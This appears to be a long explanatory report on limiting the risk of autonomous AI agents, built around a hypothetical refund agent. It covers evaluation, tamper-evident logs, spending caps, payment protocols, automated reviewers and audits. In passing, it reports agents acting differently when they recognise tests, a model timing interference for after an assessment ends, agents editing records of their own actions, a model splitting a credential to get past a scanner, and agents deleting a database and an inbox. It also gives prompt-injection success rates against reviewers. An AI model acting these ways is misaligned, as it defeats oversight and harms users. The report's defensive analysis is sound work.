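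A large sample can provide very little evidence when errors share a cause. Suppose an agent issues 1,000 refunds a week, and a fault in the courier's tracking data makes every refund wrong on one day in 100. The average failure rate is 1%, yet the agent has a 93% chance of a clean week. If errors occurred independently at the same average rate, that chance would be 0.004%. Because each fault lasts all day, a week provides seven observations instead of 1,000, and seven clean days leave open the possibility that 35% of days are bad.

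*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) shows that shared causes matter even more for harm that takes several steps. Suppose a harmful task has two steps and an agent completes each in 1% of separate tests. If the outcomes are independent, the chance that the agent completes both steps with one attempt at each is 1 in 10,000. If a hidden condition makes both steps succeed together, the chance is 1 in 100. Testing each step alone would give the same average success rate in both cases.

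#### Attackers who wait

An attacker may leave an agent alone until the platform widens its permissions. Until then, the agent's record looks exactly like that of an agent nobody intends to attack, so no analysis of the record can tell the two apart. Singh proves this for assessments of any finite length, including those that choose their tests adaptively or at random. The proof assumes that the attacker can learn when the assessment has ended and can still interfere afterwards.

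Raising the pass mark or delaying the decision doesn't solve the problem if the agent still receives the same permissions for the same length of time. Continued monitoring helps if the platform can withdraw access. In one of Singh's experiments, such monitoring reduced violations from 12 to 3.81 per 24 task opportunities, although the agent also carried out fewer tasks because it lost access. Monitoring limits the harm after an attack begins, but it can't detect the attack until some harm has occurred.

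#### Models that recognise tests

A model may also behave better when it recognises a test. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues asked models to tell evaluations from real use in 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets. They scored the models by AUC, the chance that a model rates a random evaluation as more test-like than a random piece of real use. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, and the human baseline was 0.92.

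A model that can recognise a test when asked may not notice one unprompted, and may not behave differently if it does. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 reports that the model voiced suspicion that it was being tested in about 13% of transcripts from an automated audit. When researchers suppressed internal activity they associated with such suspicion, misbehaviour increased in some tests. This suggests that the original results were somewhat too favourable, though it doesn't show how much they would differ from behaviour in ordinary use.

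Those measurements concern 2025 models. In a 2026 experiment, Singh gave a language model an adversarial goal and only unreliable hints about whether an assessment was still under way. The model inferred when the assessment had ended and concentrated its interference after that point. The experiment shows that the model could tell the two periods apart, but it doesn't estimate how often ordinary agents would use that ability, because this model was instructed to act as an outside attacker.

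For the retailer, live refunds are better evidence than invented ones with obviously fake names and order numbers. Even with live refunds, the agent can tell it is on trial if it sees that a person will approve each payment. The retailer could keep the approval step in the harness, so that the agent sends the same request at every stage and sees no difference until a refund fails.

### Stronger evidence

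Hidden test cases are harder for the agent to recognise, and they let the retailer choose which situations to test. AWS proposes mixing a small share of artificial cases into live traffic and checking that the agent calls the expected tools in the expected order and no forbidden ones. Its system keeps the results out of the production figures. If the retailer made 1% of its weekly refunds artificial, it would get ten test cases a week. Bringing the bound down to 1% would still take about 30 weeks, but all ten weekly cases could be large refunds, which otherwise arrive only five times a week. The cases have to resemble real claims, or the agent may still recognise them as tests.

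Planted errors can test the reviewers in the same way. Weber and Taneja recommend periodic checks of this kind to catch inattentive reviewers. If reviewers caught all of 59 planted errors, the retailer could be 95% confident that they miss less than 5% of errors similar to the planted ones.

Adversarial tests look for failures that ordinary customers would rarely cause. One successful attack is strong evidence of a weakness, but a clean result covers only the attacks the testers tried. How much a clean result proves also depends on what happens after an attack fails. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues consider a harmful task with four steps. Testers start the agent from each step ten times, and it never succeeds. The researchers ask how many attempts an attacker could make before the chance of completing the whole task might exceed 1%, at 97.5% confidence.

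The 40 clean tests support a limit of 169 attempts if every failure sends the attacker back to the beginning, but only ten if the attacker keeps the progress from earlier steps. A retailer that clears a conversation after a refused request could therefore draw a stronger conclusion from the same tests, as long as clearing it removes the attacker's progress. The calculation also assumes that, whatever happened earlier in the conversation, the agent is no more likely to take a harmful step in use than it was in the tests, and the tests don't check this.

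All of this depends on accurate records. METR and Redwood Research reported in August 2026 that agents had altered records of their own actions, so a platform should not rely on a record that the agent can edit. In Hua and colleagues' design, the harness records each tool call and then sends the user a signed hash, a short code calculated from every record so far. If the agent or the provider later changes a record that the hash covers, the hash no longer matches. The hash doesn't help if the harness was compromised when it made the record, a case the design excludes.

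Taneja and Weber use a similar chain, in which each record contains a hash of its own contents and a reference to the previous record, and is signed with a key held by the business. They acknowledge that the chain can reveal changes to the history but can't stop an agent with enough access to the machine from switching off the recorder. Running the recorder outside the agent's reach addresses that weakness. The retailer can also check its bank statements, which would show a payment the agent failed to log, but it would still need the order and the complaint to decide whether the refund was right.

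The November 2026 paper *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* proposes promotion rules that combine these kinds of evidence. It recommends protected logs, hidden evaluations, adversarial tests and human review, and says the agent must not be able to approve its own evidence. A business could also require a minimum observation period, results from several sources, tests under unusual conditions and no critical violations. Each expansion of the agent's permissions would cover only the actions the evidence supports, so a trading agent might be allowed to buy a few widely traded shares but not to borrow money or move funds.

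In the paper's main example, a trading agent that does well with simulated money has provided some evidence about its strategy and whether it stays within its limits, but less about how its orders would move real prices or what it would do if a broker's system failed. It should therefore make small, closely monitored trades, reversible where possible, before it receives full authority. The proposed system cannot represent an agent that behaves differently during evaluation, and the paper suggests adding a separate judgement about how representative each test is. In experiments with a simulated broker, the system reduced an agent's authority and later restored it, but the experiments did not test gradual promotion.

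## Caps on what an agent can do before someone intervenes

Promotion and demotion rules respond to evidence, so they can't stop a loss that happens before the evidence arrives. A cap limits what an agent can do in the meantime. The table shows the main kinds of cap, with settings for the hypothetical refund agent.

| Cap | Setting for the refund agent | Where to enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Amount per action | No refund above $100 | The gateway between the agent and its tools |
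| Total per period | $9,000 a day | A running total at the gateway or the payment processor |
| Number of actions | 200 refunds a day | The same running total |
| Recipients and tools | Only the card that paid for the order | The payment processor, with other tools blocked at the gateway |
| Expiry | Access ends at 6 p.m. on Friday | The system that issues the agent's access credentials |
| No irreversible acts | No deleting of order records | The permissions of the database itself |

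In their insurance design, Hua and colleagues turn most of these into rules that a program can check, such as a maximum payment, a list of approved merchants and a limit on repeated calls. After a user complains, their system checks the trace (the record of tool calls) against the rules and pays if the agent broke one. A retailer could apply the same rules before an action is carried out and refuse it if it breaks one.

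### Keeping the cap out of the agent's reach

A cap has to be enforced by software that the agent can't edit or avoid. An instruction in the prompt to keep refunds under $100 isn't enough, because a prompt injection or an ordinary mistake can override it. According to the documentation for Mandate, a tool that limits agents' spending, there is "no enforcement layer" on platforms where Mandate can't intercept tool calls, because each check happens only if the agent requests it.

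A gateway can enforce the $100 limit by checking each refund separately. The daily limit is harder to enforce because it requires a running total of what the agent has already paid, including payments made outside the gateway. If the agent can run commands and find the payment processor's password, it can bypass the gateway, so the processor should also have its own limit.

The retailer also has to decide what happens when the running total is unavailable. Dakota, which sells payment software with spending limits for agents, refuses a payment if its system can't read the data it needs to check the limit. This keeps the cap in force during an outage, but some legitimate payments will fail.

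### The exposure formula

The retailer's exposure, or largest possible loss, is

k × min(T, a × r × t)

where k is the number of copies of the agent, T is the total cap for each copy over the time before someone stops it, a is the cap per action, r is the number of actions per day, and t is the number of days needed to detect and stop the problem.

The refund agent handles about 143 refunds a day. If each refund is capped at $100 and a problem takes one day to detect, the agent could pay out 143 × $100 = $14,300. Adding a daily cap of $9,000 limits the exposure to that amount. Without either cap, an agent paying $2,000 on every claim could lose $286,000 in a day.

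Faster detection can make the daily cap irrelevant. At 143 refunds of $100 a day, the agent takes about 15 hours to reach the $9,000 cap. If staff always stopped a faulty agent within six hours, exposure would be about $3,600 with or without the cap. If they took a week, exposure would be $63,000, because the cap resets every day.

The formula should use the fastest rate the system permits, because a faulty agent might issue refunds nobody requested. The figure of 143 reflects how often customers complain. At one refund a second, the agent would reach $9,000 in 90 seconds. With only the $100 cap, it could pay out $8.64 million in a day.

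The cap's effect also depends on how a day is defined. Suppose the total resets at midnight and a fault begins at noon, before the agent has paid anything that day. At the usual rate, the agent could pay $7,150 before midnight and another $7,150 by the next noon, losing the full $14,300 without reaching the $9,000 cap on either date. A rolling 24-hour total would stop it at $9,000.

#### Ten copies with separate caps

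If the retailer runs ten copies of the agent, each with its own $9,000 cap and each able to pay 143 refunds a day, exposure rises to $90,000. All ten might fail together, since they share a model and a prompt. One bad update could also affect many retailers at once, and a single retailer's cap doesn't limit their combined loss.

The increase may go unnoticed in normal use. If the ten copies divide the existing work, each handles about 14 refunds a day and pays out at most about $1,430. None comes near its limit, so the retailer in effect no longer has a daily cap. To restore it, the retailer would need a single $9,000 limit shared by all ten copies.

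Dakota offers both shared budgets and separate limits for each recipient, and warns that confusing the two is the most common way to authorise more than intended. With a monthly limit of $10,000, three recipients could get a total of $10,000 under a shared budget, or $30,000 under separate limits.

A shared total can still fail if several copies use it at once. If $500 remains and the ten copies each request $100, a gateway that checks all ten requests before recording any payment will approve them all and exceed the cap by $500. To prevent this, the gateway has to check and reserve the money in a single step. An agent that only looks up its remaining budget doesn't reserve it, and Dakota warns that another payment may use the money first.

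Changing a cap can also reset it by accident. Dakota's customers used to have to cancel an agent's spending authority and create a new one to change its limit, which Dakota says gave the agent a fresh budget. Now earlier spending counts against the new limit. If an agent has spent $9,000 of a $10,000 monthly limit and its owner raises the limit to $20,000, the agent has $11,000 left, not $20,000.

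### Caps inside payment protocols

A retailer can build these controls into its own systems, but a shopper's agent buys from merchants that the shopper doesn't control. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in September 2025, lets the agent carry the shopper's limits in a mandate, a signed digital record of what the shopper has authorised.

AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* gives the example of a shopper who wants to buy a pair of shoes once the price drops below $100. The shopper approves that limit on a screen that no language model controls, which produces an open mandate. When the agent finds the shoes, it signs a closed mandate for that exact purchase. The credential provider checks the closed mandate against the open one before releasing the payment details. The merchant makes a similar check on the goods. AP2 requires deterministic code for these checks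 and treats the agent as a potential attacker.

An open mandate can set most of the caps in the table. AP2's *Payment Mandate* page defines fields for an amount range, a total budget, a maximum number of payments, a list of permitted payees and a range of payment dates. In its sample, the agent may spend up to $200 at one shop within an hour, and it makes a $199 purchase.

The page also defines the amount range in whole cents but mistakenly gives an example maximum of 100.50, apparently in dollars. If the checking software expected dollars, a $100 cap correctly written as 10,000 cents would authorise $10,000.

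Budgets are the weaker part of the protocol. AP2 can enforce a budget only if someone adds up all earlier payments under the mandate. To prevent double spending, it also forbids an agent to present an open mandate again unless the previous attempt was rejected. But this rule depends on the agent following it, and AP2 elsewhere treats the agent as a potential attacker. If two companies receive the same mandate and don't share records, each may approve a payment that looks valid on its own. At least one vendor, Farigate, records budget and recurrence limits in its AP2 software but doesn't yet enforce them.

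PYMNTS's *EMVCo Proposes Intent Layer for Agentic Card Payments* gives the example of an agent that may spend up to $300 a month on groceries. Its first three purchases fit the budget. The fourth exceeds it, but the card is still valid and the shop has done nothing wrong. In September 2026, EMVCo, which maintains technical standards for card payments, published a draft proposal for a shared service that would track such limits for all the companies involved. Nobody is obliged to adopt it.

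Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent* (2026) uses a similar chain of signatures. The credential provider first vouches for the shopper with a signature that lasts about a year. The shopper then signs limits for the agent that last between 24 hours and 30 days. The agent signs each final purchase, and that signature is valid for about five minutes. A shopper might ask for a racket and some balls under $300 from one named shop. Software can check the amount, the payee and the merchant, but Mastercard treats a product's name, brand, colour and size as information only. An agent that bought the wrong racket for $250 could therefore pass the checks.

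Both specifications are early versions. AP2 is at version 0.2, which added support for purchases made while the shopper is absent, according to The Paypers' *Google donates the Agent Payments Protocol to FIDO Alliance*. Verifiable Intent was a version 0.1 draft in April 2026. That month, Help Net Security's *FIDO Alliance wants to keep AI agents from going rogue* reported that the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for authentication standards, would develop both in a working group chaired by members from Mastercard and Visa. Use is limited so far. Mastercard's chief executive, Michael Miebach, said agentic commerce was in its "early days", according to The Paypers' *Mastercard and OpenAI sign agentic commerce partnership*.

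Both protocols authorise purchases, so neither would directly limit the retailer's refund agent, which returns money to customers. The retailer would have to put similar limits in its own gateway.

### Two deletions that a money cap would have allowed

A spending cap of zero wouldn't have stopped the Replit coding agent that deleted Jason Lemkin's database in July 2025, because the deletion didn't require a payment. A limit on the number of actions wouldn't have helped much either, because one command can delete a database.

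A cap on tools would have prevented the deletion, for example by giving the agent full access to a test copy but read-only access to the live database. The deletion happened during a code freeze, so the freeze evidently hadn't removed the agent's ability to change live data. If write access had expired when the freeze began, the database would have rejected the command.

In the other case, OpenClaw deleted the inbox of Summer Yue, the Meta director, an act Li calls "autonomous, immediate, and irreversible". A limit on deletions might have saved most of the inbox. For example, suppose an agent deleted ten emails a second and its owner stopped it after five minutes. It would have deleted 3,000 emails, whereas a cap of 20 a day would have limited the loss to 20. The cap would have to count emails instead of tool calls, because one call might delete thousands.

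A ban on permanent deletion would have been better still. The agent could have moved emails to a folder that kept them for 30 days and that only the owner could empty. Tomašev and colleagues likewise recommend stricter limits on actions such as deleting a database than on flagging an entry in it. Whether an action can be undone depends partly on the system around it, so a retailer with good backups can safely let its agent do more.

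Another option is to require permission for destructive acts. In the design by Hua and colleagues, an approval covers one tool call with its exact inputs, so permission to delete one email wouldn't extend to the rest.

Where the cap is stored matters particularly for OpenClaw, because an agent that can run commands on its user's machine might also be able to edit a settings file containing the cap. A restriction at the email provider would be safer, provided the agent didn't have the password to the owner's account.

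### Split payments and caps that are too tight

An agent can get around a $100 cap on each refund by paying a $2,000 claim in 20 parts. Even without an attacker, it may look for another way to finish the task after a refusal, as OpenAI's model did when it split a credential to get it past a scanner. The retailer can also cap the total refunded per order and per customer, and limit repeated calls to the refund tool. An attacker with 20 accounts could still get around the per-customer cap, in which case the daily cap would limit the loss.

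The $9,000 daily cap doesn't stop small, steady losses. Refunds average about $7,100 a day, so a thief could take another $500 a day, or $182,500 a year, without reaching the cap. Someone still has to notice the theft, because the cap only limits how fast money can be taken.

Lowering the cap to $7,500 would reduce the amount that could be stolen, but it would also stop the agent on busy days. If claims doubled after a holiday, even the $9,000 cap would probably run out before the end of the day. An attacker could also use up the $9,000 deliberately with 90 successful false claims of $100, leaving genuine customers waiting. The retailer could check its refund history to see how often a proposed cap would interrupt normal work.

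A cap disrupts normal work less if cases that reach it go to a person. In AP2, if a merchant or credential provider can't confirm that a purchase meets the limits, it can return an error, which brings the shopper back to approve the purchase directly. The refund agent could likewise pass claims to staff once it reached $9,000. But if staff raised the limit every time, the cap would soon have no effect.

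### Harms without an amount

Some harms, such as leaked credentials, have no figure to put into the exposure formula. Li imagines another, in which an agent reveals its owner's active client engagements to a second agent during a shared task. One message is enough to cause either harm, and the size of the loss depends on what the recipient does with the information.

In *Quantifying Trust*, Hua and colleagues list disclosure among the reasons total loss is hard to bound once an agent has access to valuable assets, but their loss model covers only money. They say extending it to other assets is straightforward but highly dependent on context. "Straightforward" seems optimistic, because that context is what makes a leaked client list hard to price.

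The retailer can still cap quantities related to the harm, such as the number of customer records the agent can access each day. If the refund agent needs about 143 records a day, a limit of 200 would keep a single day's leak to at most 200 customers. The retailer can also restrict where the agent sends data and deny it access to passwords. A list of approved recipients is only a partial defence, since the agent might email one customer's address to another customer who is on the list.

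A money cap also doesn't stop an agent from making promises. The gateway would block a $2,000 refund, but the agent could still email the customer that the money was on its way. The retailer might then face a dispute over whether it had to honour the promise. To prevent that, a person or a program would have to check the email before it was sent.

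## Human and automated review of agent actions

A cap limits how much a faulty refund agent can pay out, but the retailer still has to notice that the refunds are wrong. It can have an employee or software check the agent's actions, either before or after they happen. The table compares five ways of doing this.

| Form of review | What the reviewer sees | Delay it adds | What it cannot undo |
|---|---|---|---|
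| Approval before each action | One proposed refund, with the order and the complaint | Every refund waits for an employee | A wrong refund that the employee approved |
| Approval above a threshold | The same, but only for refunds over $100 | Only large refunds wait | Small wrong refunds, which nobody checked |
| Automated screening | The proposed tool call and selected parts of the trace | The time the software takes to run | Wrong refunds that the software let through |
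| Sampled audit afterwards | The full trace and the result, for a random share of refunds | None | Any payment already made |
| Review after an incident | The trace, the bank record and the harm itself | None beforehand, though the agent may have to stop during the inquiry | The loss that prompted the review |

Having staff approve every refund takes the most time. If each check takes two minutes, 1,000 refunds a week take about 33 hours. A customer who complains at midnight also has to wait until staff arrive. Requiring approval only for refunds above a threshold removes most of the review work.

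The threshold can also be an estimate of risk instead of a sum of money. Meta uses software to review code changes according to their risk. According to *RADAR at Meta* (2026), the software has reviewed more than 535,000 changes and let more than 331,000 into the company's code, and those it let in caused production incidents at one-fiftieth the rate of changes that people reviewed. People presumably got the riskier changes, so that ratio doesn't show that the software is the better reviewer.

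A reviewer who sees only the amount and the agent's explanation can judge little more than whether the explanation sounds plausible. To judge the refund, an employee needs the order and payment history from the retailer's own systems. AWS's design provides more evidence after the action by recording the agent's reasoning, the tool and inputs it chose, the policy that applied and the result. It also saves the state of the data before each action so that operators can restore it. Restoring the data would recover an overwritten order record, but not money that a customer has already spent.

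An audit reduces the loss from a wrong refund only if the retailer can still reverse the payment. Its main use is to show when the agent needs to be fixed or demoted, before it makes another thousand payments.

### How people use approvals

The best field data come from coding agents. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers Claude Code, the company's coding agent, when users had to approve each action by default. Users with fewer than 50 previous sessions turned on full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%.

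Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions (a turn is one stretch of work by the agent). Anthropic concludes that people move from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when necessary.

That is plausible, but the interruption rate doesn't show that users catch dangerous actions. In Anthropic's sample, 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrections, while 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Users who have turned off approval prompts have to interrupt to object, so part of the increase may be objections they would otherwise have made at a prompt. Anthropic adds that experienced users may be attempting harder tasks.

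The most experienced users were also unusually active. The data on experience cover people who signed up after September 19, 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions before the study appeared in February 2026 had averaged about five a day. They may have been more willing than most to trust an agent from the start. Anthropic used Claude to classify much of the activity and warns that the findings may not apply to work that is harder to check than software.

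The same study sampled 998,481 tool calls from agents that customers had built on Anthropic's models. About 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way, which Anthropic treats as an upper bound because Claude sometimes detected human involvement where there was none. The share was 87% for the simplest tasks and 67% for complex ones. Only 0.8% of actions, such as emailing a customer, appeared irreversible. A refund agent takes such actions routinely, so this low average is a poor guide to its behavior.

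Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents. Most prompts are probably harmless, so even careful users could approve 97% of them. But 62% of users had at some point turned off the checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. OpenAI's *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a sizable minority of internal users allowed every command beginning with "python", which is nearly as broad.

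Too many approval prompts can therefore leave an agent with less supervision than a few would. If the retailer made its staff approve every $8 refund, they might well start approving refunds in batches without reading them.

### Complacency and planted errors

The correction rate, which some promotion rules use as evidence of reliability, depends on the reviewer as well as the agent. If a share q of refunds is wrong and the reviewer notices a share h of those, the measured correction rate is about q × h, ignoring refunds that the reviewer corrects by mistake. If the agent gets 5% of refunds wrong and the reviewer catches 80% of the errors, the measured rate is 4%. That rate would fall to 2% if the reviewer caught only 40% of errors, but also if the agent's error rate halved and the reviewer still caught 80%.

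Weber and Taneja link this problem to research on automation complacency, in which people stop watching a machine closely because they trust it. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey's 2010 review of that research, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, found complacency among experts as well as novices, especially when other tasks competed for their attention, and concluded that simple practice didn't overcome it. An employee who clears refunds between phone calls has to divide attention in the same way.

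The retailer can distinguish between the two explanations by planting errors, because it knows how many it planted. Suppose staff catch 16 of 20 planted errors while correcting 4% of the agent's real refunds. Dividing 4% by the 80% catch rate gives an estimated true error rate of 5%. With only 20 planted errors, the catch rate could plausibly be between 58% and 92%, so the true error rate could be roughly 4% to 7%.

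Anthropic ran a large test of this kind before it changed Claude Code's default. A research vendor hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it was harmless because only the displayed text had changed. The testers refused the command 13.6% of the time. Auto mode, Claude Code's automated reviewer, blocked 89% of the same commands.

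Adding the testers' decisions to auto mode's would have stopped only six more commands, whereas auto mode blocked 800 that the testers approved. If either could have vetoed a command, together they would have stopped 943 of the 1,053, or 89.6%.

The human reviewers may have done worse than they would in their own work, because they were testing in an environment set up for the study and had no code of their own to lose. Their catch rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The drop suggests fatigue, but each tester faced only one dangerous command, so the rates compare different people, and those who reached 50 prompts may have included more fast clickers. Anthropic also sells the product that did better. Even so, the human catch rate of 13.6% is low enough that a business shouldn't assume its own reviewers catch most errors without measuring how many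 they catch.

For refunds, the harness would have to block payment on a planted error even if an employee approved it. The retailer would also leave planted errors out of the agent's record. It would count how many good refunds each employee rejects, because otherwise someone who rejected everything would get a perfect score.

### Automated approval in coding agents

Anthropic and OpenAI have both added automated reviewers to their coding agents. Anthropic introduced its version, auto mode, as a research preview in March 2026 (*Auto mode for Claude Code*, 2026). According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, new sessions on Pro, Max and Team plans now start in auto mode, while Enterprise sessions still started in Manual mode as of September 2026. In Manual mode, the user approves most actions other than reading. Other modes accept routine file edits automatically, permit only planning,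 allow only approved tools or skip nearly all checks.

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has three main settings. It can ask the user before crossing a set boundary, send those requests to an automated reviewer, or work with full access and no approvals. OpenAI's *权限*, a Chinese-language guide to permissions, recommends the first setting for most tasks.

Codex first runs commands in a sandbox. In an illustration by Trębacz and colleagues, the sandbox handles 9,280 of 10,000 actions. An automated reviewer checks the remaining 720, each of which would otherwise have interrupted a user, and it approves 713 and denies seven. After four of the denials, the agent finds a safer way to continue. After the other three, it stops and asks the user.

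#### What the automated reviewer sees

Anthropic's reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's own remarks or the results of its tools. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the agent's remarks could persuade the reviewer to make a bad decision, and that planted text usually arrives in tool results. The reviewer therefore lacks some context. For example, if an agent tries to cancel a job by number, the reviewer can't tell whether the agent looked the number up or invented it.

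OpenAI's *Auto-review* gives the reviewer a compact transcript that includes relevant tool results and the agent's visible updates, but not its hidden reasoning. The reviewer can also look up missing facts.

The evidence doesn't settle which approach is better. In Anthropic's tests, adding the agent's messages and tool results made the reviewer worse at catching actions that went beyond the user's request. OpenAI studied a different task, reviewing code changes, and found that a model caught more critical problems with fewer false alarms when it could access the whole codebase and run code. A refund reviewer would need the order record, but it could get it directly from the retailer's database instead of through the agent.

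#### Published error rates

The table gives the share of dangerous actions that automated reviewers allowed in several tests. The last row comes from a stress test that besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises.

| Reviewer | Test | Dangerous actions allowed | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 52 real actions that exceeded the user's request | 17% | Anthropic |
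| Claude Code | 1,000 invented attempts to leak data | 5.7% | Anthropic |
| Claude Code | Attacks devised by Apollo Research, after fixes | 7% | Anthropic |
| Codex | Invented actions that exceeded the user's request | 9.7% | Trębacz and colleagues |
| Codex | Invented prompt injections of three kinds | 0.7% | Trębacz and colleagues |
| Claude Code | Routine maintenance requests, varied in clarity and risk | 81% | besthub.dev |

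These rates come from different tests, so we can't use them to rank the products. The 17% figure is the closest to ordinary use, but with only 52 cases the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly decided the user had consented to it. For example, a request to "clean up" proposed code doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite the code's history.

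The stress test gave an early version of auto mode 128 scenarios, such as deleting old branches of code or restarting a service. Auto mode allowed 115 of the 142 actions that the testers judged dangerous, using another Claude model and some human checking. It lets some actions through without review, including file edits inside the project. The published rates imply that 51 of the 115 never reached the reviewer, so a more accurate reviewer would not have stopped them.

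A reviewer can also be too strict. The first stage of Anthropic's two-stage reviewer, used alone, blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of real dangerous ones. Adding the second stage, which reconsiders the actions the first blocked, cut false alarms to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. If those rates applied to 1,000 refunds a week, ten of them wrong, the first stage alone would catch about one more wrong refund than both stages together, saving $50, but it would also send about 80 more good refunds to staff at $1 each. The second stage is therefore worth having for ordinary refunds, but for $2,000 refunds the retailer should use the first stage alone and accept the extra false alarms.

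Codex's reviewer approved 99.1% of a sample of requests that users had also approved, so it seldom blocks actions that users would allow. This figure doesn't measure whether it blocks the actions it should, because a reviewer that approved everything would have scored 100%.

Anthropic also commissioned a comparison from Trajectory Labs, which tried 72 prompt injections ten times each. No attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with Codex's automated reviewer. The result is weak evidence about auto mode itself, since only 0.09% succeeded against the Claude models with the checks turned off. With full access and no reviewer, 19.03% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol, so Codex's safeguards clearly lowered the success rate, though the sandbox may account for some of the reduction. OpenAI has since released a new version of its reviewer.

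Simon Willison, a software developer, objects to using AI to review agent actions at all because its decisions are unpredictable, and he prefers a sandbox with fixed rules. Trębacz and colleagues agree that their reviewer offers no guarantee, and testers tricked it into approving commands. But the retailer would still need a way to handle the 720 requests that fall outside a sandbox. It could use caps and scripts wherever they are sufficient, and send only the remaining requests to a model or an employee.

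### What a sampled audit can catch

An audit catches a bad action only if the action is bad, the sample includes it and the reviewer notices the problem. If the bad-action rate is q, the sampling share is s and the reviewer's hit rate is h, the chance of all three for any one action is sqh. The chance of catching at least one bad action in N is therefore

1 − (1 − sqh)^N

Suppose the retailer audits 5% of its 1,000 weekly refunds, 1% of refunds are wrong, and the reviewer notices 80% of the errors in the sample. Then sqh is 0.05 × 0.01 × 0.8 = 0.0004, and the chance of catching at least one error in a week is about 33%. In about two weeks out of three, the audit would find no errors, even though the agent typically makes ten a week.

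If the retailer audited 5% of refunds, it would need about seven and a half weeks to have a 95% chance of catching a mistake, and the agent would have made about 75 mistakes by then. Auditing about 37% of refunds would give it the same chance within a week. A careless reviewer with the 13.6% hit rate from Anthropic's experiment would lower the weekly chance at 5% sampling from 33% to about 7%.

The formula assumes that errors occur independently. If a fault in the courier's data makes every refund wrong for a day, the same audit has a 99.7% chance of catching at least one of that day's 143 refunds. Sampled audits therefore detect sudden, widespread faults well but often miss rare, scattered ones. They need to run daily, because a weekly audit could leave a fault like this undetected for days.

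The retailer can also check more of the money by auditing every large refund. Fifty refunds picked at random cover about 5% of the $50,000 paid out each week. If five refunds are for $2,000 each, auditing all five and picking the other 45 at random covers nearly a quarter of the money for the same $50. The retailer still needs the random picks, because a thief who knew that staff audited only large refunds would claim small ones.

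### Who reviews, and how a provider can appeal

The agent shouldn't approve its own actions. Trębacz and colleagues point out that an agent trained to finish a task may treat an approval requirement as an obstacle, so they give the decision to a separate model with a narrower job. A second model from the same developer may share some of the agent's blind spots, which is a reason to use scripts for anything they can check. Large refunds should go to an employee who has time to examine them and the authority to refuse, and someone else should audit that employee's approvals.

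The provider knows the agent best, but it shouldn't decide whether to demote the agent because it stands to lose business. The retailer isn't neutral either. It may blame the agent for errors caused by the retailer's own outdated order records, so the provider needs a way to appeal.

Existing products allow something like an appeal against a single denial. According to OpenAI's documentation, a Codex user can approve a denied action for one retry, and the reviewer takes that approval into account but may deny the action again. Claude Code lists recent denials, and the user can retry one with manual approval. Codex gives the agent a reason for each denial. In most Claude Code sessions, according to Anthropic, the agent now gets only the fixed message "Blocked by classifier", which would be of little use in preparing an appeal.

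None of this lets a provider challenge a demotion. AWS doesn't describe a way to challenge one either, although its records would supply much of the evidence. Weber and Taneja require a demoted agent to pass the whole promotion test again and get a new authorisation from a person, and they make no exception for mistaken demotions.

In a fair process, the retailer would first tell the provider which rule the agent had broken and share the relevant traces, with customers' details removed. Somebody who had no part in the original reviews would then decide, by a fixed date, whether to restore the agent's permissions. The agent would keep its narrower permissions until then, because a delay takes some staff time, while restoring a faulty agent could do much more harm.

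The right outcome depends on why the agent failed or seemed to fail. If an attack phrase triggered a demotion under AWS's rules, but the trace showed that the agent had ignored the phrase, the retailer could return the agent to its previous stage immediately.

Weber and Taneja's system distinguishes a decline in an agent's performance from a change in how people work or in the scoring criteria. Suppose the retailer changed its returns policy on Monday without telling the provider, and staff spent Tuesday correcting refunds that followed the old policy. Those corrections shouldn't count against the provider, but the agent would still need to learn the new policy before it got its permissions back.

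Appeals are harder when the evidence comes from hidden tests. A provider must see a failed test to answer it, but it can then fix that one case and leave the underlying fault. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, dealt with this in its tests of auto mode by showing Anthropic one set of successful attacks and keeping another set secret. After Anthropic's fixes, auto mode caught about half of the secret attacks it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. A retailer could likewise disclose the failed cases, let the provider repair the agent, and decide the appeal on new cases.

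## Escrow, deposits and underwriting for single jobs

Review stops some wrong refunds and caps limit the rest, but somebody still has to bear the remaining losses. Several research groups have proposed deciding who pays for them one job at a time. Before the agent starts, the parties would agree on what counts as a failure and set aside money to cover it.

Wenyue Hua and colleagues published one such scheme, the Agentic Risk Standard, in *Quantifying Trust* in April 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that the researchers came from Microsoft Research, Columbia University, Google DeepMind and two companies, Virtuals Protocol and T54 Labs, and that T54 distributes the standard as open source. The researchers state that the views are their own, so their affiliations aren't evidence that those organisations back the standard.

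### The fee and the user's own money

The standard treats the provider's fee separately from any money the user entrusts to the agent. Some jobs put only the fee at risk. A user who pays $20 for slides and gets nothing usable loses $20. Escrow is enough for these jobs. A third party holds the fee, then releases it to the provider if the work passes an agreed check or returns it to the user if the work fails.

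Hua and colleagues put tax filing in this group, but a refund of the fee wouldn't cover the penalty for an incorrect return. A user would therefore need to consider what a failure could cost, as well as what the agent holds while it works.

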